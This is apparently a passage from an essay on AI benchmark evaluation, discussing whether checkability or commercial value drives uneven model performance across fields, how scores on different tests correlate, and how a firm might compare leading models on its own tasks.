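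Money is another possible cause besides checkability. Ho also points out that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Total wages are about nine times as high in software, so AI companies would have worked harder on code even if essays were just as easy to mark. To separate the two explanations, we would need a field that is easy to check but not lucrative, or the reverse.

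Nearly all tasks in Agents' Last Exam have automatic checks, yet scores vary widely by field, so checkability alone doesn't explain them. The two models that Sun and colleagues compared averaged between 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that training covers work close to coding far more than specialised professional work. GPT-5.5 in Codex also solves 82% of Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux, although programs mark both.

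So a task being checkable in principle doesn't mean that models have trained on it. A weaker version of the argument holds up better, in which easy checking makes training possible, but where it happens depends on money and available data. If so, the gap could close quickly in any field where somebody pays for good automatic checks. It would close more slowly for work such as choosing which four of thirty figures to mention, because people would have to agree on what a good answer is before they could automate the marking.

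### Scores that rise together

The main objection to the streetlight argument is that a model which improves on one test usually improves on others, including tests few developers could have trained for. In the past year, the best scores rose on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam, which share few tasks and have quite different graders. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Brand and Burnham argued in February that progress on such tests will go along with economic usefulness, though the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

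Models seem to improve at a similar pace even in areas where they lag. In Epoch AI's February article, Ho notes that the tasks models complete half the time were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than in METR's main results, but that task length was doubling about twice a year in both. A factor of 40 to 100 is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings, so computer use was roughly three years behind. On this view, an easily checked test is an early indicator of what models will later do in harder settings, if the delay stays constant.

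A shared trend over several years doesn't help much with choosing between two current models. Suppose that a model's score on a particular kind of work depends on its general ability, which varies between models with a standard deviation of g, and on strengths specific to that work, which vary separately with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between general ability and the score is

r = g / √(g² + s²)

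Across all models from the past two years, g might be 20 points and s might be 8, for a correlation of 0.93. Among the current leading models, g might be only 3 points with s still at 8, which lowers the correlation to 0.35. A general index can therefore track progress well over the years but be of little use for choosing between the top two models.

Recent comparisons of the leading models look like the second case. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the Epoch Capabilities Index into parts. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and had the highest score in mathematics, but was three points behind it in software engineering. In November, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch AI's own tasks, while Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx and called it bad at software engineering. On Snorkel AI's test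 of workplace agents, Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 21.2%, and the companies that make GPT and Fable have no models in the top three.

A tax firm choosing between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October would have found them level on Epoch AI's tasks. On Surge AI's tax assignments, Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI's assignments are closer to the firm's work, but there are only 50 of them, so the difference is two or three assignments and could easily be luck. The firm would learn more by giving both models 20 of last year's returns to prepare, having its accountants mark the results as they would a junior colleague's work, and recording how long the corrections take.
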